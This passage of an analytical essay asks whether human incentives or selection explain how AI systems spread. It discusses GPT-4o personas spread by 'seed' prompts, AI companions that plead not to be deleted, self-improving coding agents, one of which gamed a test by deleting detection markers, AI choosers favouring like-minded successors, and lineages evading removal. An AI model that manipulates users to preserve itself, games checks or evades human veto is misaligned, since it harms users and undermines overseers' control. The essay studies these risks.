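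OpenAI's incentives explain both decisions fairly well. The people protesting in August were paying customers, and they told the company that they needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI reports that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm the model sounds. By February, OpenAI had a substitute to offer and fewer customers to lose. The campaign helped pass some of GPT-4o's manner on to its successors, though it did not save the model itself.

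Users had different reasons for protesting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 13 percent described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model's quirks, about 27 percent expressed attachment, and 6 percent did both. Attachment is more relevant here because the model had helped to create it, while practical dependence commonly makes products hard to switch. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), one researcher warned that a model tuned to respond to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and regarded the attachment itself as a safety problem.

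But these posts come from people who chose to join a protest, so they cannot show how common such attachment was. They also don't show that GPT-4o asked anyone for help, since people may refuse to give up a model that was only friendly to them.

### Prompts that recreate a persona

Some chatbots did ask for help, according to Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and described a pattern that took off in April 2025. A user, nearly always of GPT-4o, would announce that a conscious being had "awakened" in the chatbot, then begin posting texts in which this persona (the character the model was playing) wrote about spirals, consciousness and AI rights. Many users also shared two kinds of text that could spread the behaviour. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores"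 were longer records of a particular persona, which let a user restore it later or move it to another company's model.

Lopez tried a few seeds herself, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even in GPT-5. She suspected that luck alone didn't explain GPT-4o's return in August, since its personas had led people to campaign for it. She also said that future models would learn from text on the internet that the tactic works.

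The evidence for this is weak, and one reader called Lopez's collection of cases "anecdata". She had collected 115 cases from Reddit by hand, and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She had few full transcripts, so it is often unclear how much the user did to bring about the persona. She grants that many users wanted such a persona and enjoyed showing it off. Her judgement that most of the personas harmed their users was an impression.

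Nobody counted how many new personas each seed produced, so the growth factor of a seed is unknown. The cases might resemble one another because seeds passed from user to user, or because GPT-4o tended to produce the same character when people talked to it in a certain way. Several of Lopez's observations favour the second explanation. The boom followed an update to GPT-4o in late March, users were upset to find that strangers had received the same revelations, and the phenomenon declined when OpenAI withdrew the model in August. In the comments on a later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, someone tracking cases reported that only about half were still active in December.

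Other readers of Lopez's post questioned the word "parasitic". One suggested that the users thought they were helping fellow sentient beings in trouble, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. Another thought the impulse came from the humans, and that the chatbot reflected their half-formed ideas back. A third pointed out that nobody had trained ChatGPT by keeping the versions that persuaded users to spread them. Lopez answered that a persona can be parasitic even if the user has good motives, and that the AI's flattery had made many users feel more important.

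*Persona Parasitology* offers a better reply to the third reader. It argues that the pattern of text is what spreads, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona may sincerely want to be kind to its user while the text that produces it spreads in ways that harm the user. Such texts can undergo selection without any selection during the model's training, because users edit them, discard some and share others. If this were happening on a large scale, variants should specialise, with some suited to Reddit and others to Discord, or to people with no interest in mysticism. According to the essay, if the personas still all look alike in late 2026, that will be evidence against strong selection.

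Such a pattern may arise without human patrons. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found similar themes of consciousness and persistence in ideas that spread among AI agents, and judged the risk "real but currently limited".

### How much one conversation can do

There is much better evidence that AI can persuade people to part with money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the person's view of a British policy. AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Their advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. The AI systems wrote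 about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people each talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company, or to an AI about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants a new £1 bonus. By then neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

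A short-lived effect could be quite useful to a patron-seeking AI that needed only one act, such as copying a prompt or signing a petition. To keep a user subscribed, it would have to persuade them repeatedly, though a companion that talks to its user every evening has many chances to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also told Claude to plead for a well-known charity, using facts about what donations achieve. A plea on the AI's own behalf would probably depend more on affection or pity, and people might resent it.

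### Poodles and cannabis

An AI system might win patrons by what it says. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether that would mean anything more than that people like the system. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the substance that makes users high. Boudry says of poodles what he and Friederich said of spaniels, that people breed fluffy dogs because they like them and talk of manipulative genes adds nothing. If an AI system hooks its users in the same way, he sees a familiar problem of addiction, in which the purposes still belong to the people who profit.

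The two examples differ in where the preference comes from. People presumably liked soft, fluffy things before there were poodles, so their taste can explain the breed. Some of the demand for strong cannabis comes from people whose earlier use has made them want more. But growers deliberately chose the potent plants because buyers paid for them, and those profits explain why the plants spread. The cannabis example shows that a product can change what its buyers want, but not that anything other than human incentives determined which plants people grew. A useful test case would need a trait that changes people's preferences and that nobody bred for that purpose.

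### A companion that asks to stay

Suppose two AI companions are equally useful and good company, and differ only in that one sometimes asks its user to keep it running and recommend it to friends. At the start, 900 people have the quiet companion and 100 have the pleading one. In an average month, 90 percent of the quiet companion's users keep it and every 100 users bring in 5 new ones, for a growth factor of 0.95. For the pleading companion, 95 percent keep it and every 100 bring in 10 new users, for a growth factor of 1.05. After two years there are about 263 quiet companions and 323 pleading ones, so the pleading companions have grown from a tenth of the total to more than half.

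In one version of the story, a company trained the plea on purpose. It charges $20 a month and knows that the plea raises a user's chance of staying each month from 90 to 95 percent. That extends the average stay from ten months to twenty and raises what a typical user pays from $200 to $400, before counting any friends the user brings in. Boudry is right about this version. The company wants the money and has found a way to get it, as the cigarette makers did. A fine larger than what the plea earns would make the company drop it, perhaps even before the law came into force.

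The company could produce the plea without planning it. It might test many versions, release whichever one keeps subscribers longest, and never notice that this version pleads. This would be what Darwin called unconscious selection, but we could still predict the result from what is profitable for the company. GPT-4o's appeal may have arisen in a similar way, since OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that made the model too flattering.

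In another version there is no company. People run companions on their own computers, using a free model and a text file that describes the companion's character and memories. During a conversation about a sad film, one companion writes, "Please don't let me disappear." The user is touched, saves the conversation in the file and shares the file with a friend. Companions that start from this file tend to make the same request. Other companions have said thousands of other things that people forgot. Suppose 100 files eventually contain the plea and 900 do not, and that people keep and share them at the same rates as before. The plea then spreads exactly as fast as it did under the company, but nobody earns anything from it, and nobody chose it because it would spread.

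Boudry objects that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone. That may be true of the model in this story, since people would go on using it with or without the plea, but the plea itself has a stake in the thin sense that Boudry accepts for genes. He allows that a moth's genes have an "interest" in a misleading wing pattern, even though the moth knows nothing about deceiving birds, because the genes' later frequency depends on whether the pattern works. The plea's later frequency likewise depends on how well it moves people.

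### Preferences that the plea has changed

An incentive account can still explain much of the version without a company. Maria, one of the users, keeps her companion because she would feel guilty about deleting it, and she gives a copy to her brother because she thinks he is lonely. A defender of incentive accounts can add up many such decisions and conclude that the plea is common because people respond to pleas, just as poodles are common because people like fluffy dogs.

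But this explanation takes Maria's guilt as given, although the plea produced it. Before she talked to either companion, she might have been indifferent between them or preferred the quiet one. After a month with the pleading companion, she does not want to lose it. Human attachments to chatbots do seem to develop over time. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users in which relationships with chatbots generally formed gradually, through continued conversation. An explanation of why so many companions plead has to start before Maria had her preference. Of all the things companions happened to say, pleading changed people in a way that made them keep and copy the file.

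Economists can account for changing tastes. Becker, for example, later modelled addicts as people who foresee how today's consumption will affect what they want tomorrow. If Maria foresaw her guilt and accepted it in exchange for company, her original preferences would explain the outcome. This is less plausible if she started the companion to practise her Spanish and never expected it to ask for anything. Even perfect foresight would explain only why she accepted a pleading companion. The text available for her to download would still depend on what earlier users had kept.

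A selection account also needs human psychology. The reader who proposed misguided altruism correctly argued that an account which treats people as black boxes cannot predict which text will spread. The growth factor of 1.05 depends entirely on what people do, and one could estimate it in advance only by knowing what motivates them.

The claim that companions spread by manipulating users is useful if it predicts something different from the claim that they spread by suiting users' tastes. Suppose some files acquire a stronger plea, in which the companion describes its fear of being switched off. Users enjoy these conversations less but feel worse about ending them, and renewals rise. If companions spread because people like them, as poodles do, this version should become less common, but if they spread through guilt, it should become more common. Researchers could test this by asking new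 users which companion they would choose, asking them again after a month, and offering some of them a setting that turns the plea off. If most would choose the companion without the plea beforehand, and many later turn the plea off with relief, the plea did not spread by giving people what they wanted.

So premise 3 holds for only some patron-seeking systems. It fails for a companion that people merely like, and it adds little where a company trained the plea for profit, because the company's incentives explain the plea's spread. It holds where a system's behaviour has changed what its patrons want and became common because of that change, not because anyone planned it. The stories about seeds and spores describe something like this, but no one has shown that it happened on any scale.

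Even then, people still decide, and others can influence their decision. Helpful systems can gain from human support, as they do in the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, but only if people give support in return for help, and a plea can win support without any help. A service that let users move their saved memories to a quiet companion would make leaving less painful. If it reduced monthly renewals of the pleading companion from 95 to 80 percent, the growth factor would fall from 1.05 to 0.9, and the plea would start to die out without a ban. OpenAI did something similar when it gave its newer models more of GPT-4o's warmth before retiring GPT-4o. Before first talking to a companion, when it has not yet influenced their preferences, users could also set a date for reviewing it.

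## AI systems that choose other AI systems

According to Premise 4, selection explains what spreads when nobody decides what spreads. Identical copies of a computer worm are one exception, because selection needs differences to act on. AI systems that choose their own successors could be another, because each successor would still result from a decision, even though no human made it.

Boudry and Friederich think that AI outside human control need not evolve blindly. A system that understood its own situation could decide which new features to develop and which to keep or drop. They ask why AI systems far more intelligent than humans would put up with trial and error when they could be "masters of their own fate". On this view, someone is always making these decisions, first humans and then AI systems.

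Boudry and Friederich support this with a long trend. Natural selection was once the only source of complex adaptations, but people now breed livestock and edit the genes of crops, and rich countries have escaped the famines and high child mortality that drive natural selection. They tentatively expect natural selection to recede further as intelligence increases. But families decide how many children to have without coordinating. If some want more children than others, and their children inherit that preference, those families will make up a growing share of the population, however carefully each one plans. Selection can therefore continue under intelligent choice, as long as the choosers differ in ways that affect how many successors they leave.

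### Selection, learning and search

*Agent-directed evolution* is change in a lineage planned by AI systems that choose or design their successors. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin suggested in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms might pass from people to the organisms, and that evolution would then go much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put numbers on this idea.

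They compare three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population changes only because some lineages leave more offspring than others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also decide how many variants of themselves to try in each generation, test them, and keep the best one.

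Individuals in the model choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation only one of the actions succeeds, the same one for everybody, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members choose *a*. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded. If a share *f* choose *a*, the lineage loses

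*p* log(*p/f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

of expected logarithmic growth per generation, which Lo and Zhao call its growth regret. Suppose *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6 and a lineage carries on as before, with 40 percent of its members choosing *a*. Its regret is then 0.081, so it typically falls about 8 percent further behind a well-adapted lineage in each generation.

Lo and Zhao simulated this change in a population where one individual in 10,000 already had the new best behaviour. Darwinian evolution took 145 generations on average to cut the population's regret to 1 percent of its starting value, because the rare lineage first had to become common. Lamarckian evolution took 22 generations when learning closed a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten, with each additional variant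 helping less.

The order can change, because learning beats selection in the long run only if the share of the gap it closes per generation exceeds 1 − *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour. In this example the threshold is 7.8 percent. The advantage of agent-directed over Lamarckian evolution follows largely from the model's assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always recognises the best one. The agent decides how hard to search but not what counts as an improvement, which is the more important decision for premise 4.

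Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The searching lineage reaches that target just as fast as it would the right one, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. But natural selection still depends on the offspring individuals actually leave, so the lineage with the best behaviour eventually takes over, though this can take a very long time. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the best-adapted lineage gains only about half a percent per generation. It would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half the population.

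Selection therefore operates even while the choosers are still deciding. It has little effect when they are all moving toward the behaviour that spreads best, and more when they are moving toward a different one. In the model, the behaviour that spreads best is also the correct one, so selection corrects the evaluator's mistake. With AI systems, the correct behaviour might not be the one that spreads best. Systems that choose honest successors might be choosing well and still make up a shrinking share of all systems, because other systems' successors spread faster.

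### Who does the choosing today

Müller and his co-authors cited the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) as a step towards open-ended evolution. In this system, AI proposes changes to coding agents, and humans set the standard for judging them. It started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that directs its work on programming tasks. In each round, an agent from an archive rewrote its own software to produce a new agent, while the language model stayed the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original.

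A fixed rule determined which agents would have descendants, and the agents could not change it. An agent was more likely to become a parent if it had a high test score and few children so far. Zhang and colleagues had chosen both the rule and the tests, so they were breeding the agents, with AI as the source of variation. As with other breeding, this could produce high scores without the trait the breeders wanted. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools by removing the markers that would have exposed such claims.

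In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) let the AI make the choice. Their system, ELITE, proposes several improvements in each generation and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then reads the resulting programs, works out which changes fit together and writes a single successor that combines them. ELITE does not run the candidates on coding tests during this process. Fixed scripts check only that the programs run and stay within the permitted changes.

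ELITE's success rate on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent in the same comparison, a difference of less than one task, but took 8.8 times as long. When Ren and colleagues removed the fixed checks, ELITE's performance fell sharply.

ELITE is a small counterexample to premise 4. No human decides which changes the successor inherits, yet selection explains very little, because each generation has a single successor and no other lineages compete with it. The AI still had little freedom, because people wrote the instructions for choosing, designed the checks and measured the result.

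Other systems fall in between. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors, scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. People still set the tests, but an agent can now gain by producing good successors as well as by doing good work. The system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) picks parents partly by their test accuracy and partly by their rank in comparisons, which Ren and colleagues say a language model makes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent let the AI edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

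AI also does a growing share of the work at the companies that build the largest models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figure of 26 percent for August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. In February, Claude had led under 1 percent of the work. Claude did none of the work without human involvement.

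METR, an outside research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study on 5 November 2026 after examining Anthropic's internal work for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this speed-up. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that figure. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement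 more than usual.

These figures measure work and speed, not who chooses. Claude could do 90 percent of the work on a new model, and managers could still decide not to release it. Claude could also have a large influence on every later model while doing only 1 percent of the work, if that work was judging which candidates to keep. For premise 4, it would be more useful to know how often people review these judgements and how often they overrule them.

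### Do the choosers have goals?

If AI systems choose their successors, perhaps an incentive explanation can start from the systems' goals, as economists start from the goals of a firm's owner. This requires that the systems compare their options and act on the comparison, because an incentive in the purely structural sense is just another name for the growth factor.

Boudry denies that present systems have goals of their own. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an urge to stay alive. A language model has narrow targets that depend on the context, and it does nothing unless someone prompts it. Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that many AI products are loose collections of models that run briefly for a particular job, so there is no lasting entity to have a goal. Estep (2026) similarly writes in *Instrumental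 succession* that a leading AI model contains goals "as a river contains water", since they come from its many users and keep changing.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, defends talk of AI drives and motivations as "useful and predictive" and notes that people inside the leading AI companies routinely talk this way. Boudry objects that the question is whether a single system's drives are coherent enough for it to count as one agent. One of his readers replied that AI agents already pursue goals over limited periods and that these periods are getting longer.

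Both sides can be right about an AI system that chooses successors. Boudry and Friederich accept that a chess program behaves as if it wanted to win, and anyone predicting its next move should assume it does. Similarly, if someone tells an AI system to pick the most accurate of twenty coding agents, we can expect it to prefer the ones that make fewer mistakes, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

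If an AI system's goal comes from an instruction and lasts only as long as the instruction does, a human is still in charge. If a company tells its AI system to choose successors for speed instead of accuracy, and the system does so, the company's incentives explain the choice, and a fine on the company could change it. If Boudry is right about present systems, the ordinary incentive explanation covers most of their choices.

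It would cover less if the AI system had a preference that persisted when its instructions changed. Suppose the system follows each new instruction but breaks ties between equally good candidates by picking the one that learned from the choosing system's earlier answers. Knowing about this preference would help us predict its choices, and we could reasonably call the preference a goal. But it might be only a bias left over from training, which no offer or threat could change. Unlike insurers who learn of a coming fine, an AI system with a fixed bias would go on choosing as before. An account based on the system's goals could therefore predict what spreads without giving a government any way to bargain with the system.

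Writers on AI risk have long argued that an AI system with a fixed goal would protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these things help with almost any goal. Estep observes that companies already do this for their models by guarding them against theft and interference, making them more capable, and buying chips and electricity for them. He thinks that control over important decisions may gradually pass to AI systems as a result, even if they don't seek it. Human incentives would then explain the handover, but they might not explain what the AI systems chose afterwards.

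### Choosers that favour their own kind

Even if AI systems have goals of their own, and these goals explain every choice of successor, we still need to explain why systems with those goals are the ones choosing. People built the first systems that chose successors, but earlier AI systems chose the later ones. The systems that choose therefore form a population, and they may differ in ways that affect how many successors they leave.

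In an invented case, 1,000 AI systems choose the designs for the next generation. Of these, 990 are impartial and consider only ability. The other 10 are partial, which means that when candidates are equally able, they pick one that will choose as they do. Suppose that each partial system therefore leaves 1.5 successors of its own kind for every one that an impartial system leaves. After *t* generations, the ratio of partial to impartial systems is

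(1/99) × 1.5<sup>*t*</sup>

The partial systems start at 1 percent of the population. They become the majority after 12 generations, with 57 percent, and reach 97 percent after 20.

The systems' preferences explain each choice. Selection explains why most of the choosers have this preference, even if no system planned or wanted that outcome. An incentive account based on AI systems' goals would therefore be incomplete in the same way as one that took Maria's guilt about deleting her companion as given.

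The argument assumes that successors inherit their predecessors' preference about which systems to choose. If only 80 percent of a partial system's successors keep that preference and the rest are impartial, partial systems level off at 40 percent of the population, short of a majority. If fewer than two thirds keep it, the preference dies out. Copying a model's weights would pass the preference on almost perfectly, but a new design might not.

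Selection can make a preference for a certain kind of successor more common only if the systems doing the choosing also differ in that preference. In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and ELITE, the underlying language model stays the same from one generation to the next. If its weights contain such a preference, every descendant has it, so selection cannot make it more common.

The argument also assumes that the choosers compete and that nothing outside the group cancels the advantage. Suppose partial systems produce slightly worse successors because they consider something besides ability when candidates are nearly equal. If the people who pay for the computers then cut these successors' share of computing enough to reduce their number by 40 percent, the partial systems' relative growth falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and they become rarer. The impartial systems could also learn to recognise partial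 candidates and reject them.

The argument would fail if one AI system chose every successor, or if many systems followed a common plan that they could enforce. There would be no rival choosers to outgrow the rest, so that system's choices or the common plan would explain what spread, and premise 4 would be false. Boudry and Friederich's phrase "masters of their own fate" fits this case best. It fits less well when thousands of systems have different goals and each controls its own successors but none controls the whole population.

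The coordinated chooser would need the power to stop anyone else from producing successors and the ability to recognise candidates that would choose differently from itself. Without that ability, it would be in the same position as the developer whose checks missed the hidden cheats. Small errors could also add up. If the chooser's goal has a 99 percent chance of surviving each handover, it has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100. With only one chooser, this would be drift rather than selection. But if an error split the systems into two groups with different goals, and both groups could produce successors, the group that produced more would begin to take over.

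## Where the threshold would lie

Even if thousands of AI systems chose their own successors, people today could stop the process by switching off the computers it runs on. If people lost that ability, human incentives would explain much less about which systems spread. Writers on evolving AI have placed the threshold at different points between these two situations.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers will not evolve into humans' successors unless they can copy themselves entirely without human help and get steadily better at it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in a passage that Boudry quotes, look for the point at which an AI system is complex enough for evolution to make it more complex. They think reaching that point may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a later milestone,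 an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. These proposals combine several simpler conditions, and a system can meet one condition without meeting the others.

### What each condition would detect

A model's ability to copy itself is the easiest condition to test, because a developer can ask the model to do it in a closed network before release. Success is an early warning, but a model that succeeds may never copy itself in use. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the developer still decides how many copies there are. The test would also miss a chatbot companion that cannot copy anything but spreads because its users share its text file.

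Copying without a human decision for each copy fits premise 3 more closely, but plenty of harmless software already spreads this way. When a web shop is busy, its hosting software starts more copies of the shop's program and shuts them down again at night. The shop's owner chose the rule for making copies, can cancel it and pays for the result, so her incentives explain the number of copies quite well. A useful version of this condition would therefore have to cover who can change the rule.

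Selection can act when copies have heritable differences that affect how much they are copied. Detecting these differences requires knowing which copies descend from which and how many descendants each variant leaves. But dogs bred by people also differ in this way, so meeting this condition doesn't show who controls the copying. The condition would also exclude a worm that filled the internet with identical copies.

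Customers cannot constrain a system whose income does not depend on human buyers, but suppliers perhaps still can, by refusing to rent it servers. A threshold based on this kind of income also misses worms, which run on stolen computing power and need no income. It is also hard to verify that a system has crossed the threshold, because a cryptocurrency's public ledger shows which wallet made a payment but not whether a person controls that wallet.

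The remaining candidate is the loss of an effective human veto, the point at which people could no longer end a lineage, whoever or whatever starts the copies. This is closest to what the argument needs, but it is also the hardest to test. To find out for certain whether they could remove a lineage from the whole internet, people would first have to let it spread there.

### Rana and Singh's proposal

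In their July 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh proposed a way to assess whether a system has become evolvable. The assessment would cover the whole system around a model, including its memory and tools, and they list five properties to look for:

1. The system can copy itself or create new instances.
2. Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or the merging of models.
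4. Some variants do better than others because of rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales, survival or the evasion of controls.
5. The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a robot.

An ordinary coding agent could have all five properties on Rana and Singh's list. It may start helper agents, keep notes between sessions, write its own tools, compete for subscribers and run commands on its user's computer, yet its owner could still cancel it at any time. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own software, would also score highly, although researchers set the rules and pay for the computers. The list is therefore useful for identifying systems that could evolve, but much less useful for identifying systems that people no longer control. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but don't specify one for any of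 the five properties.

Their main example has a related problem. In Continual Harness, an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run, and can also update the underlying model. This is learning by a single agent, and selection could act on the results only if somebody, or the agent itself, made copies that differed and then spread at different rates.

The letter's release rules are more definite. They bar AI systems from obtaining cloud computing by themselves or putting themselves into service unsupervised. Each variant must carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke and must run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. An independent party must log its riskier actions. Before release, developers must run shutdown tests to check that the system still accepts correction in conditions unlike its training.

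Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records, including prompts, memory, tools and merged models. Inspectors could then estimate a growth factor for each variant, which nobody managed to do for the prompts that spread GPT-4o's personas. But records and signatures work only where people cooperate. Criminals will not keep lineage records for their worms, and a hijacked television box runs whatever the hijacker installs, even if it is unsigned.

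### The veto test

The idea of a human veto can be made more exact by imagining that every human stops supporting a lineage. Nobody starts another copy, pays its bills or repairs its machines, and people go on removing the copies they find. Let *c* be the average number of new copies that one instance starts by itself in a month, and *r* the share of instances that people remove or that fail. The monthly growth factor is then

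1 + *c* − *r*

so the lineage shrinks whenever *r* is larger than *c*. With 0.3 new copies and 0.5 removals per instance a month, the growth factor is 0.8, and 1,000 instances fall to about 69 in a year. With the same copying and only 0.2 removals it is 1.1, and 1,000 instances grow to about 3,100. The insurers' sales agents start no copies of their own, so for them *c* is zero and any removals at all will finish them off eventually.

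The test should set *r* to the highest removal rate that people could reach at a cost they would accept, so that it detects lost control rather than neglect. If *r* were the actual removal rate, the useless file-sorting program would pass the test at first and fail once the offices had a cheap scanner, even though they could have removed it all along if they had thought it worth the expense.

How much disruption people would accept to stop a self-spreading system depends on the harm it does. They could stop almost any computer worm by cutting off the world's electricity, but nobody would do this to get rid of a nuisance. They would accept more disruption if a lineage was killing people. Human incentives therefore help determine where the threshold lies, even though the test is about what happens when human support ends.

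An average removal rate can also be misleading. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 instances are on well-kept machines, where people remove half of them each month, and 50 are on neglected machines, where people remove a fifth. Copies land on the same kind of machine as their parents, and every instance makes 0.3 copies a month. The average removal rate at the start is 0.485, and if it stayed there, about 86 instances would be left after a year. Instead there will be about 222, including 157 on neglected machines, where their number is growing. Because the total falls during the first few months, an inspector who looked only at that figure would think the lineage was dying out.

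Cotra's milestone is a different test: in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. The AI systems would then have to run the power stations and make the chips themselves, but nobody would be trying to delete them. A worm running on hijacked television boxes might survive a veto by living people, yet stop running if those people died and the electricity failed. Living humans might easily destroy a colony of self-sufficient robots that could have outlasted them.

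Cotra thinks a fully self-sufficient AI population is plausible within five to ten years of January 2026, whereas Lee believes it may never arrive. They debate the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the role of tacit knowledge, meaning skills people have but cannot easily write down. But the incentive account can fail before AI systems become self-sufficient. A power company supplies electricity to a computer worm without knowing that the worm exists, so the company's wish for profit does not explain why one worm spreads faster than another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* adds another threshold, beyond which AI lineages no longer gain by helping people.

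### Persistence without evolution

A lineage that passes the veto test can persist without evolving. If the 1,000 instances that grow to 3,100 are all identical, selection played no part in the growth.

Now suppose ten of the 1,000 have notes on how to avoid the usual scanners, which lower their removal rate from 0.2 to 0.1. If their copies inherit the notes, about 89 instances have them after a year, and their share has risen from 1 percent to nearly 3 percent. They become the majority after 53 months. If copies don't inherit the notes, only about three of the original ten are left after a year, and none of their descendants have notes. The notes lower the removal rate equally in both cases, but selection makes them more common only if copies inherit them.

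A lineage can also evolve even if it would fail the veto test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents evolve, but they would all stop if the researchers switched off the computer.

### How complete human control must be

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to act before a lineage can persist or evolve without people. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is to keep AI reproduction under central human control that is "absolute and complete", because incomplete control risks breeding resistance, as happens with antibiotics. They also think an AI system can be dangerous without being clever, just as the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without intelligence.

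The veto test shows when imperfect control would be dangerous. Take the shrinking lineage, with 0.3 copies and 0.5 removals a month. Before it dies out, its 1,000 instances will make a further

1,000 × *c*/(*r* − *c*)

copies, or 1,500. If one new copy in a thousand inherits a change that lets it avoid removal, we should expect one or two such copies, and it takes only one that survives to start the lineage growing again. If people raise removals to 0.9 a month, the lineage makes 500 more copies, and the expected number of escapes falls to 0.5. But if they leave removals at 0.5 and cut copying to 0.03, it makes only about 64 copies, with 0.06 expected escapes.

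Müller and his co-authors are right to put controlling reproduction ahead of cleaning up afterwards. Their word "absolute" is too strong for a small lineage, where partial control of copying leaves little chance of an escape, but much more reasonable for a large one. If the lineage started with a million instances instead of 1,000, the same partial control would allow about 64 escapes.

The demand has a precedent in robotics. *Robot Evolution* proposed that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility with a kill switch, and argued that robots as intelligent as animals could already do serious harm, especially in groups. A central facility is practical for robots because building them takes parts and a place to assemble them. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it at home without either, so complete central control would require either preventing such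 downloads or watching what people do with their own computers.

Boudry and Friederich also wrote that humans must stay in control of AI reproduction, and that decisions to copy or discard systems should follow some overarching principles of planning. Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents. But relying on a single central authority would remove the protection he sees in breeders' varied tastes, and a fault its inspectors could not see might spread to every system they approved. The case for central control is therefore much stronger for systems that copy themselves than for every AI model people want to run.

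### A veto that nobody wants to use

Patron-seeking AI fails the veto test but still poses a problem for the incentive account. The pleading companion does not copy itself. If its users stopped passing it on and 5 percent of them still left each month, 1,000 companions would fall to about 540 in a year. If all the users deleted their files, the companions would disappear at once.

People still have complete control over this companion, but the plea spreads by changing how they want to use that control. A test that begins "suppose every human stopped supporting it" cannot detect this, because it assumes away the effect that keeps the companion going. The test similarly misses the hidden cheats among the coding assistants, because their developer could delete them all at any time but does not know they exist.

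One could repair the test by comparing users' support with the choices of people the system has not yet influenced. Even if most of them would decline the pleading companion, a regulator might hesitate to take it from adults who say they are happy with it. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4o and could retire the model against its users' wishes only because it owned the servers.

### The cases compared

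The last column of the table gives the result of the veto test with removals at a cost that people would accept.

| Case | Can copy itself | No human decision for each copy | Heritable differences affect copying | Income without human buyers | Survives a human veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
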